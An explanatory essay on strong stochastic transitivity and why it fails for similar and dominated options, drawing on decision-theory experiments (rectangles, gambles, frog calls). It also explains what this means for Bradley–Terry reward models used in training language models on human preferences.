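# Why strong stochastic transitivity fails for similar and dominated options, and what this means for Bradley–Terry reward models

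## What is strong stochastic transitivity, and which models assume it?

Preferences are transitive when someone who prefers a to b, and b to c, also prefers a to c. Economists and psychologists rely on this property because it lets them assign each option a number, higher for better options, and predict choices by comparing the numbers. But a person who picks a over b today may pick b over a tomorrow, so theorists have restated transitivity in terms of probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity is the most demanding of the three main probabilistic versions. Roughly, if people usually choose a over b and usually choose b over c, then they choose a over c at least as reliably as they make either of those choices. The standard way of training language models on human preferences assumes this rule.

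### Choices as probabilities

People often choose differently when they see the same pair of options again. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed experiments in which people chose twice between gambles with about the same expected value but different risk. People typically switched on about a quarter of the pairs. In one of the larger studies in the review, John Hey (2001) gave 53 people the same 100 pairs of gambles in each of five sessions and paid them according to the gambles they chose. They switched on 11 percent of the pairs between the first two sessions, with everyone switching at least once, and still switched on 9 percent between the last two. Participants had to pick one gamble from each pair, so some of the switching may be random choice between gambles they valued equally.

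That can't be the whole explanation, though. Rieskamp and colleagues also describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee varied the prize in a gamble and asked people to accept or reject it. As the prize grew, the rate of acceptance rose smoothly along an S-shaped curve, much like the curve for judging which of two sounds is louder. If people had a fixed threshold, they would have rejected the gamble every time below some prize and accepted it every time above. So the frequency of a choice seems to reflect how much better one option is, as well as which one is better.

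To account for inconsistent choices, Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, preferred to put probabilities into the axioms of the theory. They also considered calling the inconsistencies mistakes, or treating a dollar now and a dollar in ten minutes as different options, so that nobody ever faces the same choice twice. A third alternative was to count every reversal as indifference, but they thought this would probably leave people indifferent about nearly everything. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, also used probabilities, and defined a person as preferring a to b if they choose a more than half the time.

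P(a,b) is the probability that a is chosen when a and b are offered as a pair. One of the two must be chosen, so P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. He and Natenzon point out in *Moderate Utility* that this probability can be interpreted in two ways. Psychologists usually mean how often one person chooses a over repeated trials, while economists who study demand usually mean the share of a population that prefers a. The definitions and theorems are the same under both interpretations, but a population can violate a condition that each of its members satisfies.

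### Three strengths of transitivity

All three versions start from the same condition, that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2. They differ in what then has to be true of P(a,c):

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** P(a,c) is at least 1/2.
- **Moderate stochastic transitivity:** P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c).
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** P(a,c) is at least the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

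Suppose P(a,b) = 0.6 and P(b,c) = 0.8. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least 0.5, the moderate version at least 0.6, and the strong version at least 0.8. Any choice probabilities that satisfy the strong version also satisfy the other two.

The weak version only concerns the direction of preference. If a beats b 95 percent of the time and b beats c 95 percent of the time, it still allows a to beat c only 51 percent of the time, which is implausible. He and Natenzon measured how much the moderate version adds by counting the ways to rank the pairs from most to least lopsided. Three options form three pairs, which can be ranked in six ways (ignoring ties). The weak version allows all six, the moderate version excludes the two in which P(a,c) comes last, and the strong version allows only the two in which P(a,c) comes first. The differences grow quickly with the number of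 options. With five, the moderate version allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that the weak version allows.

Davidson and Marschak proved that strong transitivity holds exactly when P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 implies P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c) for every c. In this form, which is often easier to think with, the better of two options does at least as well as the other against every rival.

Strong stochastic transitivity fails if P(a,b) = 0.6 and P(b,c) = 0.8, as before, but P(a,c) = 0.7. The moderate version still holds, since 0.7 is more than 0.6, and the direction of preference is consistent, since a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. But no single ranking of a and b fits these numbers, because a wins when the two are compared directly, while b does better against c, winning 80 percent of the time to a's 70 percent.

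### One score for each option

That clash is the reason the strong version matters for modelling. Most theories of probabilistic choice, as the psychologist Paul Slovic remarked, make the probability of choosing one option over another depend only on how much each is worth. The usual name for this assumption is simple scalability. Formally, each option x has a score u(x), and

P(a,b) = F(u(a), u(b)),

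where F strictly rises with the first score and strictly falls with the second. F can otherwise have any shape. What the assumption excludes is any influence on P(a,b) from the particular pairing, for instance from how alike a and b are.

Simple scalability implies strong transitivity, and Rieskamp and colleagues give a version of the proof. Because P(a,b) and P(b,a) add up to 1, two options with equal scores must each win half the time. So if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, then u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c). Since u(b) ≥ u(c), a beats c at least as often as it beats b, so P(a,c) ≥ P(a,b). Since u(a) ≥ u(b), a beats c at least as often as b does, so P(a,c) ≥ P(b,c). Hence P(a,c) is at least the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c).

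In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved the converse, that if choices obey strong transitivity, some set of scores accounts for all of them. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives a full proof. Any option r can serve as the reference, and every other option's score is the rate at which it beats r. Under strong transitivity, an option that wins a direct comparison also does better against r, and two options that do equally well against r do equally well against everything else. The scores of a and b therefore determine P(a,b).

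The theorem needs a strict version of the rule, in which P(a,c) must exceed the larger of P(a,b) and P(b,c) whenever both are above 1/2. Ryan gives an example with three options where P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(a,c) all equal 2/3. This satisfies the ordinary strong version but not simple scalability, because b must score higher than c, so a would have to beat c more often than it beats b. Ryan shows that the ordinary version matches a slightly looser model, at least when the set of options is countable. That model still has one score per option but lets F be flat in places. The difference hardly matters for experiments, because a finite number of choices can't distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference.

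Tversky and Russo's theorem also covers a third condition, which they called independence. Under this condition, if a beats c at least as often as b does, then a also beats any option d at least as often as b does. The choice of rival therefore never changes which of two options does better. The earlier condition about rivals follows when d is b itself. Since b against itself counts as an even split, a must beat b at least half the time. Experimenters can test independence directly by measuring two options against one rival, then against another, and checking whether the order changes.

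The strong version matters because of this equivalence. If people reliably violate strong stochastic transitivity, then every model that predicts choices only from a single score per option is wrong about those choices, whichever curve it uses to turn scores into probabilities.

### The Bradley–Terry model requires more

The Bradley–Terry model is the best-known member of this family. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it in 1929. Its formula is

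P(a,b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)) = σ(u(a) − u(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It turns any difference in score into a number between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into 1/2.

Since P(a,b) rises with u(a), falls with u(b) and depends on nothing else, the model is a case of simple scalability, and strong transitivity follows. But the formula fixes much more than that. Divide P(a,b) by P(b,a) to get the odds of a against b, and the result is e^(u(a) − u(b)). The difference between a and c is the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, so the odds multiply:

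odds of a against c = (odds of a against b) × (odds of b against c).

In the running example, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so the odds of a against c must be exactly 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.857. Strong transitivity is less restrictive, and 0.81 or 0.99 would also satisfy it.

He and Natenzon give an equivalent form of the multiplication rule, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce in 1959: P(a,b) × P(b,c) × P(c,a) must equal P(a,c) × P(c,b) × P(b,a). Three separate choices, one from each pair, can form a cycle in two ways. Either a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, or all three results are reversed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two cycles are equally likely.

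Real data sometimes come close to this. Cattelan reprints a survey of 303 students in Vienna about where they would like to spend a semester abroad. Leaving out those with no preference, London beat Paris by 186 to 91 and Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59. Multiplying the odds predicts that London beats Milan 81 percent of the time, and it actually won by 221 to 56, or 80 percent. Among the less popular universities, however, St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 to 134 and Barcelona beat Milan by 132 to 104, yet St. Gallen beat Milan only by 140 to 135. These counts violate both strong and moderate stochastic transitivity, but the margins are so thin that chance could easily have produced the violations. Any test of these rules has to account for chance when the options are close in value.

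### From the most to the least restrictive

The Bradley–Terry model is the most restrictive in a series of models, each a special case of the next. The next models in the series are based on score differences, with P(a,b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), where F can be any increasing function with F(x) + F(−x) = 1. The classic example besides Bradley–Terry is Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function. It gives 0.863 for P(a,c) in the running example, so the choice between the two curves makes little difference there.

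Simple scalability is looser still, because F can depend on more than the gap between the two scores. The distinction never shows with three options, a point that goes back to Davidson and Marschak, but it can with four. Suppose that P(w,x) = 0.7, P(x,y) = 0.6, P(y,z) = 0.6, P(w,y) = 0.75, P(x,z) = 0.8 and P(w,z) = 0.9. Every set of three obeys strong transitivity, so some set of scores explains the choices, but score differences don't. The gap between w and x must be larger than the gap between y and z, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. Adding the gap between x and y to both makes the gap between w and y larger than the gap between x and z. P(w,y) would then have to be larger than P(x,z), but it is smaller.

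Two further models assign values to options without assuming strong transitivity. The moderate utility model divides the difference in value between two options by a distance between them, and the weak utility model does the same with a looser notion of distance. As He and Natenzon proved, these models correspond exactly to moderate and weak transitivity, respectively.

| Model | P(a,b) depends on | P(a,c) when P(a,b) = 0.6 and P(b,c) = 0.8 |
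|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | difference in score, through the logistic function | exactly 0.857 |
| Score differences | difference in score, through any rising curve | above 0.8; one exact value for a given curve |
| Simple scalability | the two scores, in any way that rises with one and falls with the other | above 0.8 |
| Moderate utility | difference in value divided by a distance | above 0.6 |
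| Weak utility | the same, but the distances need not obey the triangle inequality | above 0.5 |

(The table has "above" where the definitions have "at least" because these models all imply the strict versions of the rules. The triangle inequality is the requirement that going from a to c directly is never longer than going by way of b.)

### Reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, as an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons: a person, or sometimes another AI, sees two answers to a prompt and picks one. In the standard approach, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes, they then use the rewards to train a language model by reinforcement learning, so that it produces answers with higher scores. The link between the comparisons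 and the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward in the role of the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(chosen answer, prompt) − r(rejected answer, prompt)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all N comparisons. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigned to the choice the person actually made. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1.39, that probability is 0.8 and the comparison adds 0.22 to the sum. If the person had picked the other answer, the probability would be 0.2 and the comparison would add 1.61. Confident errors are therefore expensive. For a pair of answers on which people split 80 to 20, taken alone, the average loss is lowest when the gap in reward is exactly 1.39 (the logarithm of 4, the odds).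 The loss thus fits the size of the majority, and not only its direction, which is why a rule about the strength of preferences bears on reward models at all.

Both rewards in the formula are for answers to the same prompt, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the Bradley–Terry assumption in the same way. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would change neither the differences between those rewards nor the loss. The comparisons alone therefore can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Similarly, Cattelan notes that the results of two taste tests can't be put on one scale if the tests have no drink in common. Strong transitivity therefore constrains a reward model only across three or more possible answers to the same prompt.

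*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists transitivity among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, meaning that if one answer beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives preference cycles as one way people violate the model. Both are right, but a cycle violates even weak transitivity, and preferences can violate the model without forming one. Suppose people choose answer a over b 60 percent of the time, b over c 80 percent of the time, and a over c 70 percent of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and they rank the answers clearly as a, b, c. Yet no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages, because under Bradley–Terry the first two imply that people choose a over c 85.7 percent of the time.

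## What do the examples of the pony, the bicycles and the recordings show?

Around 1960, several theorists used invented examples to argue that real people would have preferences like the 60, 80 and 70 percent above. Later writers often conflate two of these examples. The economist Gerard Debreu's example, about recordings of Debussy and Beethoven, is an objection to Luce's theory of choice among three or more options, but it does not violate strong stochastic transitivity. The objection to strong stochastic transitivity itself comes from the statistician L. J. Savage's example about a pony and two bicycles.

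### Debreu's recordings

Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior* covers choices from sets of any size. Luce started from the requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer, as Rodríguez describes in an explanation of the multinomial logit model. It follows that each option has a positive weight v, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of everything on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with v = e^u.

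Debreu reviewed the book in 1960. His counterexample, as Blavatskyy notes in *Debreu's choice model* (2024), used a recording of the Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony under different conductors. Suppose that a listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven with probability 3/5, and is equally likely to choose either Beethoven over the other. These probabilities satisfy strong transitivity, which requires the Debussy to beat the second Beethoven at least 3/5 of the time because it beats the first that often and the two Beethovens tie. The odds also multiply as Bradley–Terry requires (3/2 × 1 = 3/2), and weights of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven reproduce all three probabilities exactly.

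When the listener can choose from all three recordings, Luce's theory gives the Debussy a probability of 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the two Beethovens 57 percent between them. So a listener who usually prefers Debussy would usually choose Beethoven, merely because the shop stocks the symphony under a second conductor. More plausibly, the listener would still choose the Debussy about 60 percent of the time, and the Beethovens would split the other 40 equally. But then adding the second Beethoven raises the odds of the Debussy against the first from 3:2 to 3:1, which violates Luce's axiom. The objection also holds if the listener prefers Beethoven. If each Beethoven beats the Debussy 3/5 of the time, the weights are 2, 3 and 3, and under the theory, adding the second Beethoven cuts the Debussy's share from 40 percent to 25.

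Most people now know this objection as the red bus/blue bus problem. In Rodríguez's version, travellers choose between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. If half of them take the train when the only alternative is the red bus, the train and the red bus have equal weights. Under the model, adding a blue bus of the same weight would reduce the train's share to a third. But the buses differ only in colour, so one would expect half the travellers to stay on the train and a quarter to take each bus. Equal weights again fit the choices between any two options, since each pair splits evenly.

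Blavatskyy shows that one of the two assumptions can hold without the other. In his model, every pair obeys the Bradley–Terry formula, but choices from three or more options follow a different rule. With a weight of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, his formulas give the Debussy a probability of 3/5 and each Beethoven 1/5, which is consistent with Debreu's objection. One can therefore accept that objection and still defend Bradley–Terry for pairs.

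A shared name has probably helped to blur the difference between two conditions. Economists usually use "independence from irrelevant alternatives" to mean Luce's condition on odds, while Rieskamp and colleagues use it to mean a condition on pairs that is equivalent to strong transitivity. Debreu's listener satisfies the condition on pairs but violates the one on odds.

### The pony and the two bicycles

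Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes published Savage's example in 1965, crediting him. In He and Natenzon's retelling, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The store owner brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell. The child still can't decide between bicycle and pony. But when a parent makes the child choose between the two bicycles, the child immediately picks the one with the bell.

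Only choices from pairs appear in this story. Call the bicycle with the bell a, the plain bicycle b and the pony c. The child's behaviour then suggests the following probabilities:

- P(a,b) = 1, because the bell settles the choice between the bicycles.
- P(b,c) = 1/2, because the child is torn between the plain bicycle and the pony.
- P(a,c) is only slightly above 1/2, because the child is still torn when the bicycle has a bell.

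Because P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, strong transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least the larger of the two, which is 1. The bell would therefore have to end all of the child's hesitation between a bicycle and a pony. Moderate transitivity requires only that P(a,c) be at least 1/2, and the child's choices satisfy it.

No set of scores can reproduce these choices either, because a single number per option cannot represent an improvement that is obvious but worth very little.

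In 1972, Amos Tversky recast the example as a choice among a trip to Paris, the same trip plus a little money, and a trip to Rome. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, added the money to the Rome trip instead. In their version, people choose Rome over Paris with probability 0.5, Rome plus a dollar over Rome with probability 1, and Rome plus a dollar over Paris with probability 0.51. Their example has the same structure as Savage's, but they cite Debreu's review among their sources for why such violations occur.

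Mellers and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem by asking people how strongly they prefer one option, as well as which one they prefer. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone might rate their preference for Rome plus a dollar as 1 over plain Rome and 1 over Paris, and their preference between Rome and Paris as 0. Those answers satisfy a version of strong transitivity for ratings. Everybody takes the extra dollar, so the choice probability is as high as it can be, yet nobody thinks the dollar matters much. Treating a choice probability as a measure of how much better an option is confuses how consistently people choose it with how strongly they prefer it.

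### Georgescu-Roegen's bundles

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had already made the argument in abstract form in 1958. He and Natenzon describe two bundles of goods, such as two baskets of groceries. A consumer is equally likely to choose either, because comparing them involves many hard trade-offs. If we add a little to one bundle, the consumer clearly prefers it to the original, but the trade-offs against the other bundle are no easier.

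Georgescu-Roegen's axioms, which Lenfant (2018) sets out in *Probabilising the consumer*, bring this plausible explanation close to a proof. One axiom is that a consumer always chooses a bundle that has more of at least one good and no less of any other, "however small the difference". Georgescu-Roegen argued that people rely on physical measurement as well as their senses, so a shopper who can't taste an extra gram of sugar can still read the weight on the packet. Another axiom is continuity. As a bundle x changes gradually, the probability of choosing x over some fixed bundle also changes gradually, except at the point where x becomes identical to the fixed bundle.

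If a consumer chooses two different bundles, b and c, equally often, then by continuity a small enough addition to b gives a bundle, a, that beats c at most 51 percent of the time. But a has more than b, so it beats b every time. Strong transitivity would then require a to beat c every time as well. Strong transitivity therefore fails if both axioms hold and at least one such pair of bundles exists.

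The continuity axiom needs its exception because a bundle slightly larger than b is always chosen over b and one slightly smaller never is, so the probability of choosing it jumps from 0 to 1 as the amount passes through b. There is no such jump against c. Another axiom says that enlarging a bundle always raises its chances against any rival, unless the consumer is already certain. The addition in the example therefore slightly raises the bundle's chances against c and makes the consumer certain to choose it over b.

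An even split between the bicycle and the pony need not mean that they are worth exactly the same to the child. If they were, any improvement to the bicycle, however small, would make it worth more, and a perfectly discerning child would take it. A child who still hesitates after seeing the bell therefore can't have been indifferent in the sense used in ordinary consumer theory. The original 50 percent came at least partly from the difficulty of comparing a bicycle with a pony, and adding a bell doesn't make that comparison easier. This argument assumes that people in this position keep hesitating, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

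### Does the argument need certainty?

The story is weak where it assumes a probability of exactly 1, because Luce treated certainty separately. *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) restores a part of Luce's axiom that later writers usually leave out. The rule about odds applies only if every option in the set has some chance of beating every other in a direct comparison. If one option never beats another, removing it from the set does not affect the choice among the rest. Critics at the time thought Luce's treatment of certainty was artificial.

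In the bicycle example, the clause removes the plain bicycle because the child never picks it over the one with the bell. The axiom then requires only that the child choose from all three as if the bicycle with the bell and the pony were the only options. It doesn't restrict how often the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony, so a probability of 0.51 is allowed. The full axiom by itself therefore does not rule out Savage's story.

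However, Luce's theory as a whole doesn't allow the child's choices. Horan points out that Luce's book also contains a transitivity requirement for choices made with certainty: if P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2 and one of them is 1, then P(a,c) must be 1. The child breaks this rule. Horan also proves that this requirement is equivalent to strong transitivity for anyone who obeys the full choice axiom.

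The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so no finite scores in a Bradley–Terry model can give a probability of exactly 1 that the child chooses the bicycle with the bell. This limitation alone would hardly matter, because a probability of 0.9999 is close enough for any practical purpose.

Suppose instead that the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 95 percent of the time, still splits evenly between the plain bicycle and the pony, and picks the bicycle with the bell over the pony 52 percent of the time. The 95 percent is realistic for a plainly better option, since He and Natenzon describe an experiment with gambles in which students chose such an option that often. Every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, so Luce's special clause no longer applies. Strong transitivity requires the bicycle with the bell to beat the pony at least 95 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry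 requires exactly 95 percent, because it multiplies the odds, and 19 to 1 times 1 to 1 is 19 to 1. If the scores are chosen to match the two comparisons with the pony instead, the model predicts that the child picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one only 52 percent of the time.

Strong transitivity fails whenever the plain bicycle beats the pony at least half the time and the bicycle with a bell wins more often against the plain bicycle than against the pony. The example therefore doesn't depend on the 95 percent figure. Strong transitivity would fail even if the bicycle with a bell won 60 percent of the time against the plain bicycle and 52 percent against the pony.

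### If the pony ranks between the bicycles

The violation of strong transitivity can disappear if the plain bicycle and the pony are not exactly tied. Suppose the child chooses the pony over the plain bicycle 52 percent of the time, and the bicycle with the bell over the pony 51 percent of the time. The order is now bell, pony, plain. Strong transitivity requires the bicycle with the bell to beat the plain one at least 52 percent of the time, and it does so 95 percent of the time. Bradley–Terry still fails, because multiplying the odds gives about 53 percent for the choice between the bicycles, far below 95.

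To close this gap, suppose the store also offers the same pony with a ribbon, which the child picks over the plain pony 95 percent of the time, and that every choice between a bicycle and a pony falls between 45 and 55 percent. If strong transitivity held, the four options would have a consistent order, with one of the two improved options first. If the bicycle with the bell came first, it would beat the pony with the ribbon at least half the time. Since the pony with the ribbon beats the plain pony 95 percent of the time, the bicycle with the bell would then have to beat the plain pony at least 95 percent of the time, but it does so at most 55 percent of the time. If the pony with the ribbon came first, the same contradiction would arise with the plain bicycle. Strong transitivity therefore fails for these four options, whichever way the child leans between bicycles and ponies.

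## How often do the three forms of transitivity fail in experiments?

Savage's example depends on people still hesitating between two very different options after one improves slightly. Experiments have found this hesitation in choices between gambles and between celebrities, and something similar when frogs choose mates. The clearest demonstration comes from judging the areas of rectangles, where answers are right or wrong regardless of taste.

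### Judging areas

Tversky and Russo published the rectangle experiment in 1969, along with their theorem about scores. Inmates of a Michigan prison saw many pairs of rectangles and picked the one in each pair that they thought had the larger area. He and Natenzon reproduce the results for three of the rectangles. Rectangle a is slightly larger than b and c, which have equal areas. But b has nearly the same shape as a, while c has a different shape. The inmates chose as follows:

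- They picked a over b 85 percent of the time.
- They picked a over c 67 percent of the time.
- They split evenly between b and c.

Since a beats b 85 percent of the time and b ties with c, strong transitivity requires a to beat c at least 85 percent of the time. It fails because a beats c only 67 percent of the time. Moderate transitivity holds because it requires only 50 percent.

This is Savage's example without the certainty, with a as the bicycle with the bell, b as the plain bicycle and c as the pony. Unlike the value of a bell, the differences in area can be measured exactly, and a exceeds b by the same amount as it exceeds c. The inmates detected this difference more reliably when the shapes were alike, so something other than its size affected their choices. Differences in taste can't explain the result, although the inmates may have differed in how a rectangle's proportions affected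 its apparent size.

### Gambles, celebrities and frogs

Nobody can measure the true gap in value between two options, so experimenters who study preferences have usually counted violations of transitivity. They estimate the choice probability for every pair in a set of options, then check every group of three (a triple) and record how often each form of transitivity fails. Rieskamp and colleagues collect three early results. In 1961 Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt had people choose between gambles for money that differed in variance (how widely the possible payoffs are spread), and strong transitivity failed in 25 percent of triples. In 1962 Betty Griswold and Luce, whose own theory implies strong transitivity, found that it failed in 26 percent of triples when the prizes were cigarettes. In 1971 Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno asked people which of two celebrities they would rather talk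 to for an hour, and it failed in 46 percent of triples.

Weak transitivity, which concerns only the direction of preference, held up much better. Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive preferences lists seven earlier experiments that tested it and found no significant violation. One of them is Griswold and Luce's, in which strong transitivity failed in a quarter of the triples.

The frog data come from a 2015 study by Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, which He and Natenzon also describe. Female túngara frogs choose a mate by the sound of his call. Lea and Ryan recorded hundreds of choices between pairs of calls, which differed in speed and in a measure of how attractive they were apart from speed. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63 percent of trials, A over C in 84 percent, and B over C in 69 percent. Strong transitivity requires at least 84 percent for B over C, and Bradley–Terry predicts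 90. Moderate transitivity requires at least 63, so it holds again. Explanations based on how people handle numbers, or on what they think an experimenter wants, would not cover this case.

### A large test without dominated options

Mellers and colleagues ran the most detailed test of all three rules, in three experiments with students at Berkeley. They built 36 gambles, each paying a prize or nothing, by combining six prizes, from $3 to $56.70, with six probabilities of winning, from 0.05 to 0.94. The 36 gambles form 630 pairs, but they used only the 225 trade-off pairs, in which one gamble has the better chance and the other the bigger prize. So violations in this design can't come from pairs like the two bicycles, where one option is better in every way that matters.

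To form a triple from such pairs, one picks three of the six probabilities and three of the six prizes, and gives the biggest prize to the smallest probability. There are 20 ways to choose each set of three, so the design contains 400 triples.

For each pair, participants chose the gamble they would rather play and then rated the strength of their preference from 0 to 80. The first experiment had 48 students and no money at stake. The second had 24 students, who knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money. In the third, 40 students chose between gambles with losses instead of gains.

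Mellers and colleagues used the ratings to test their earlier suggestion that people might satisfy the strong rule if they could express how slight some of their preferences were. They applied the three rules first to the median rating for each pair, then to choice probabilities based only on which gamble each person had picked, and finally to each person's ratings separately. The table gives the percentage of triples that broke each rule, using the median across participants for the individual ratings.

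| Rule and measure | Gains | Gains, real money | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, median ratings | 32 | 36 | 23 |
| Strong, choices | 44 | 49 | 64 |
| Strong, individuals | 48 | 48 | 58 |
| Moderate, median ratings | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Moderate, choices | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Moderate, individuals | 20 | about 20 | 21 |
| Weak, median ratings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, choices | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak, individuals | 3 | 3 | 4 |

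Rating the strength of preference reduced violations, especially with losses, where the rate of strong transitivity violations fell from 64 to 23 percent. Even with ratings, strong transitivity failed at least five times as often as moderate transitivity. Real money made little difference.

The individual figures are higher partly because each person rated each pair only once, so a single careless answer can create a violation. Taking the median over many people removes much of this noise. In the two experiments with gains, it reduced moderate violations by roughly two thirds or more, but strong violations by only a quarter to a third. This suggests that careless answers do not explain a large part of the strong violations. The contrast is smaller with losses, where taking the median also reduced strong violations by more than half.

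### Where the violations occur

One of the triples, which Rieskamp and colleagues converted from ratings to choices, consists of these gambles:

- Gamble A gives a 29 percent chance of $3.
- Gamble B gives a 5 percent chance of $17.50.
- Gamble C gives a 9 percent chance of $9.70.

Options A, B and C are each worth about 87 cents on average. Participants chose A over B with probability 0.59 and B over C with probability 0.72. Strong transitivity requires a probability of at least 0.72 for A over C, and Bradley–Terry predicts 0.79, but the observed probability was 0.51. Rieskamp and colleagues present this as a violation of strong transitivity, but it also violates moderate transitivity, which requires at least 0.59. The evidence for the second violation is weaker because the two experiments with gains had only 72 participants between them, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

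B and C are both long shots with nearly the same chance of winning, so a participant can compare them mainly by their prizes, and $17.50 is a lot more than $9.70. A is a different kind of bet. Choices are most lopsided between B and C, the two similar gambles.

Mellers and colleagues give another example, from the ratings. The gambles are a 52 percent chance of $3, a 5 percent chance of $31.50 and a 9 percent chance of $17.50, each worth a little under $1.60 on average. The median strength of preference was 10 for the first over the second, 22 for the second over the third, and 12 for the first over the third. Under strong transitivity, the last number should have been at least 22. Slightly more than half of the participants showed this pattern individually, so it isn't an artifact of taking medians. The second and third gambles again have similar chances of winning and very different prizes.

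Mellers and colleagues compared the triples that broke the strong rule with those that did not, and found that violations tended to involve at least one pair with a small difference in one respect and a larger difference in the other. This held whether the similarity was in the probabilities or the prizes, and the same tendency appeared with losses. They suggested that people give less weight to small differences, and built a "contrast-weighting" model on this idea. They describe the pattern in the violations without a separate statistical test, but Rieskamp and colleagues report that Mellers and Karen Biagini later reanalysed several data sets and found strong evidence for it.

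### How many violations would chance produce?

A violation rate of 32 or 44 percent is hard to judge without a benchmark. One comes from He and Natenzon, who counted six possible rankings of the three probabilities in a weakly transitive triple. Strong transitivity allows two of these rankings, and moderate transitivity allows four. If all six were equally likely, strong transitivity would fail 67 percent of the time and moderate transitivity 33 percent.

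Moderate transitivity failed in 4 to 8 percent of triples when Mellers and colleagues used choices, far below the 33 percent expected by chance. Strong transitivity failed less often than chance in the two experiments with gains, but with losses it failed in 64 percent of triples, barely below the rate expected from random order.

Much of the strong rule's success comes from the moderate rule, because any triple that breaks the moderate rule also breaks the strong one. Among triples that obey the moderate rule, ordering the three probabilities at random would break the strong rule half the time. In the choice data, about 42, 45 and 61 percent of these triples broke it. So once we know that P(a,c) is not the lowest of the three, the strong rule is little better than a coin toss at predicting whether it is the highest, and it does worse with losses.

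A tougher comparison for individuals is with someone who picks gambles and ratings at random. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which form a cycle, so this person would break the weak rule in a quarter of the triples. They would also break the moderate rule in half and the strong rule in three quarters. Real participants typically broke the weak rule in 3 or 4 percent of triples, and none broke it in more than 21 percent.

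Even if people obeyed strong transitivity exactly, an experiment with a limited number of choices would record some violations. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds for a triple with P(a,b) = 0.8 and P(b,c) = 0.55, so that P(a,c) is 0.83. If an experimenter collects 48 independent choices from each pair, the measured frequencies will appear to violate strong transitivity more than a third of the time, because 0.80 and 0.83 are too close to distinguish with so few choices. They will almost never appear to violate moderate transitivity, because 0.83 is far above 0.55.

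So sampling error alone could produce rates like the early 25 and 26 percent, and perhaps much of the 44 percent in the first experiment by Mellers and colleagues. It could also make strong violations frequent and moderate ones rare. The raw counts are therefore weaker evidence against the strong rule than they look, and later authors who cite them as overwhelming rely on them too heavily. But sampling error can't explain why violations cluster around similar pairs, because it doesn't specifically favour those pairs. The clustering and the rectangles together are much better evidence against the rule than any percentage of failed triples.

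### Tversky's intransitive gambles

If weak transitivity fails, people's preferences form a cycle, so no ranking or set of scores fits their choices. This seems to be rare, with rates of 0 to 4 percent in the data from Mellers and colleagues. But Tversky set out to show that experimenters can produce such cycles on purpose, and he said explicitly that he was not asking whether preferences are transitive in general.

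Tversky used five gambles, from a to e. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each step from a to e lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so e offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Participants saw the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those small differences between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to notice the difference between gambles that were far apart and choose the one with the better chance of winning.

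Tversky held a preliminary session with eighteen Harvard students and invited back the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times from every pair. The first participant chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent. Even weak stochastic transitivity requires that a then be chosen over e at least half the time, but this participant chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

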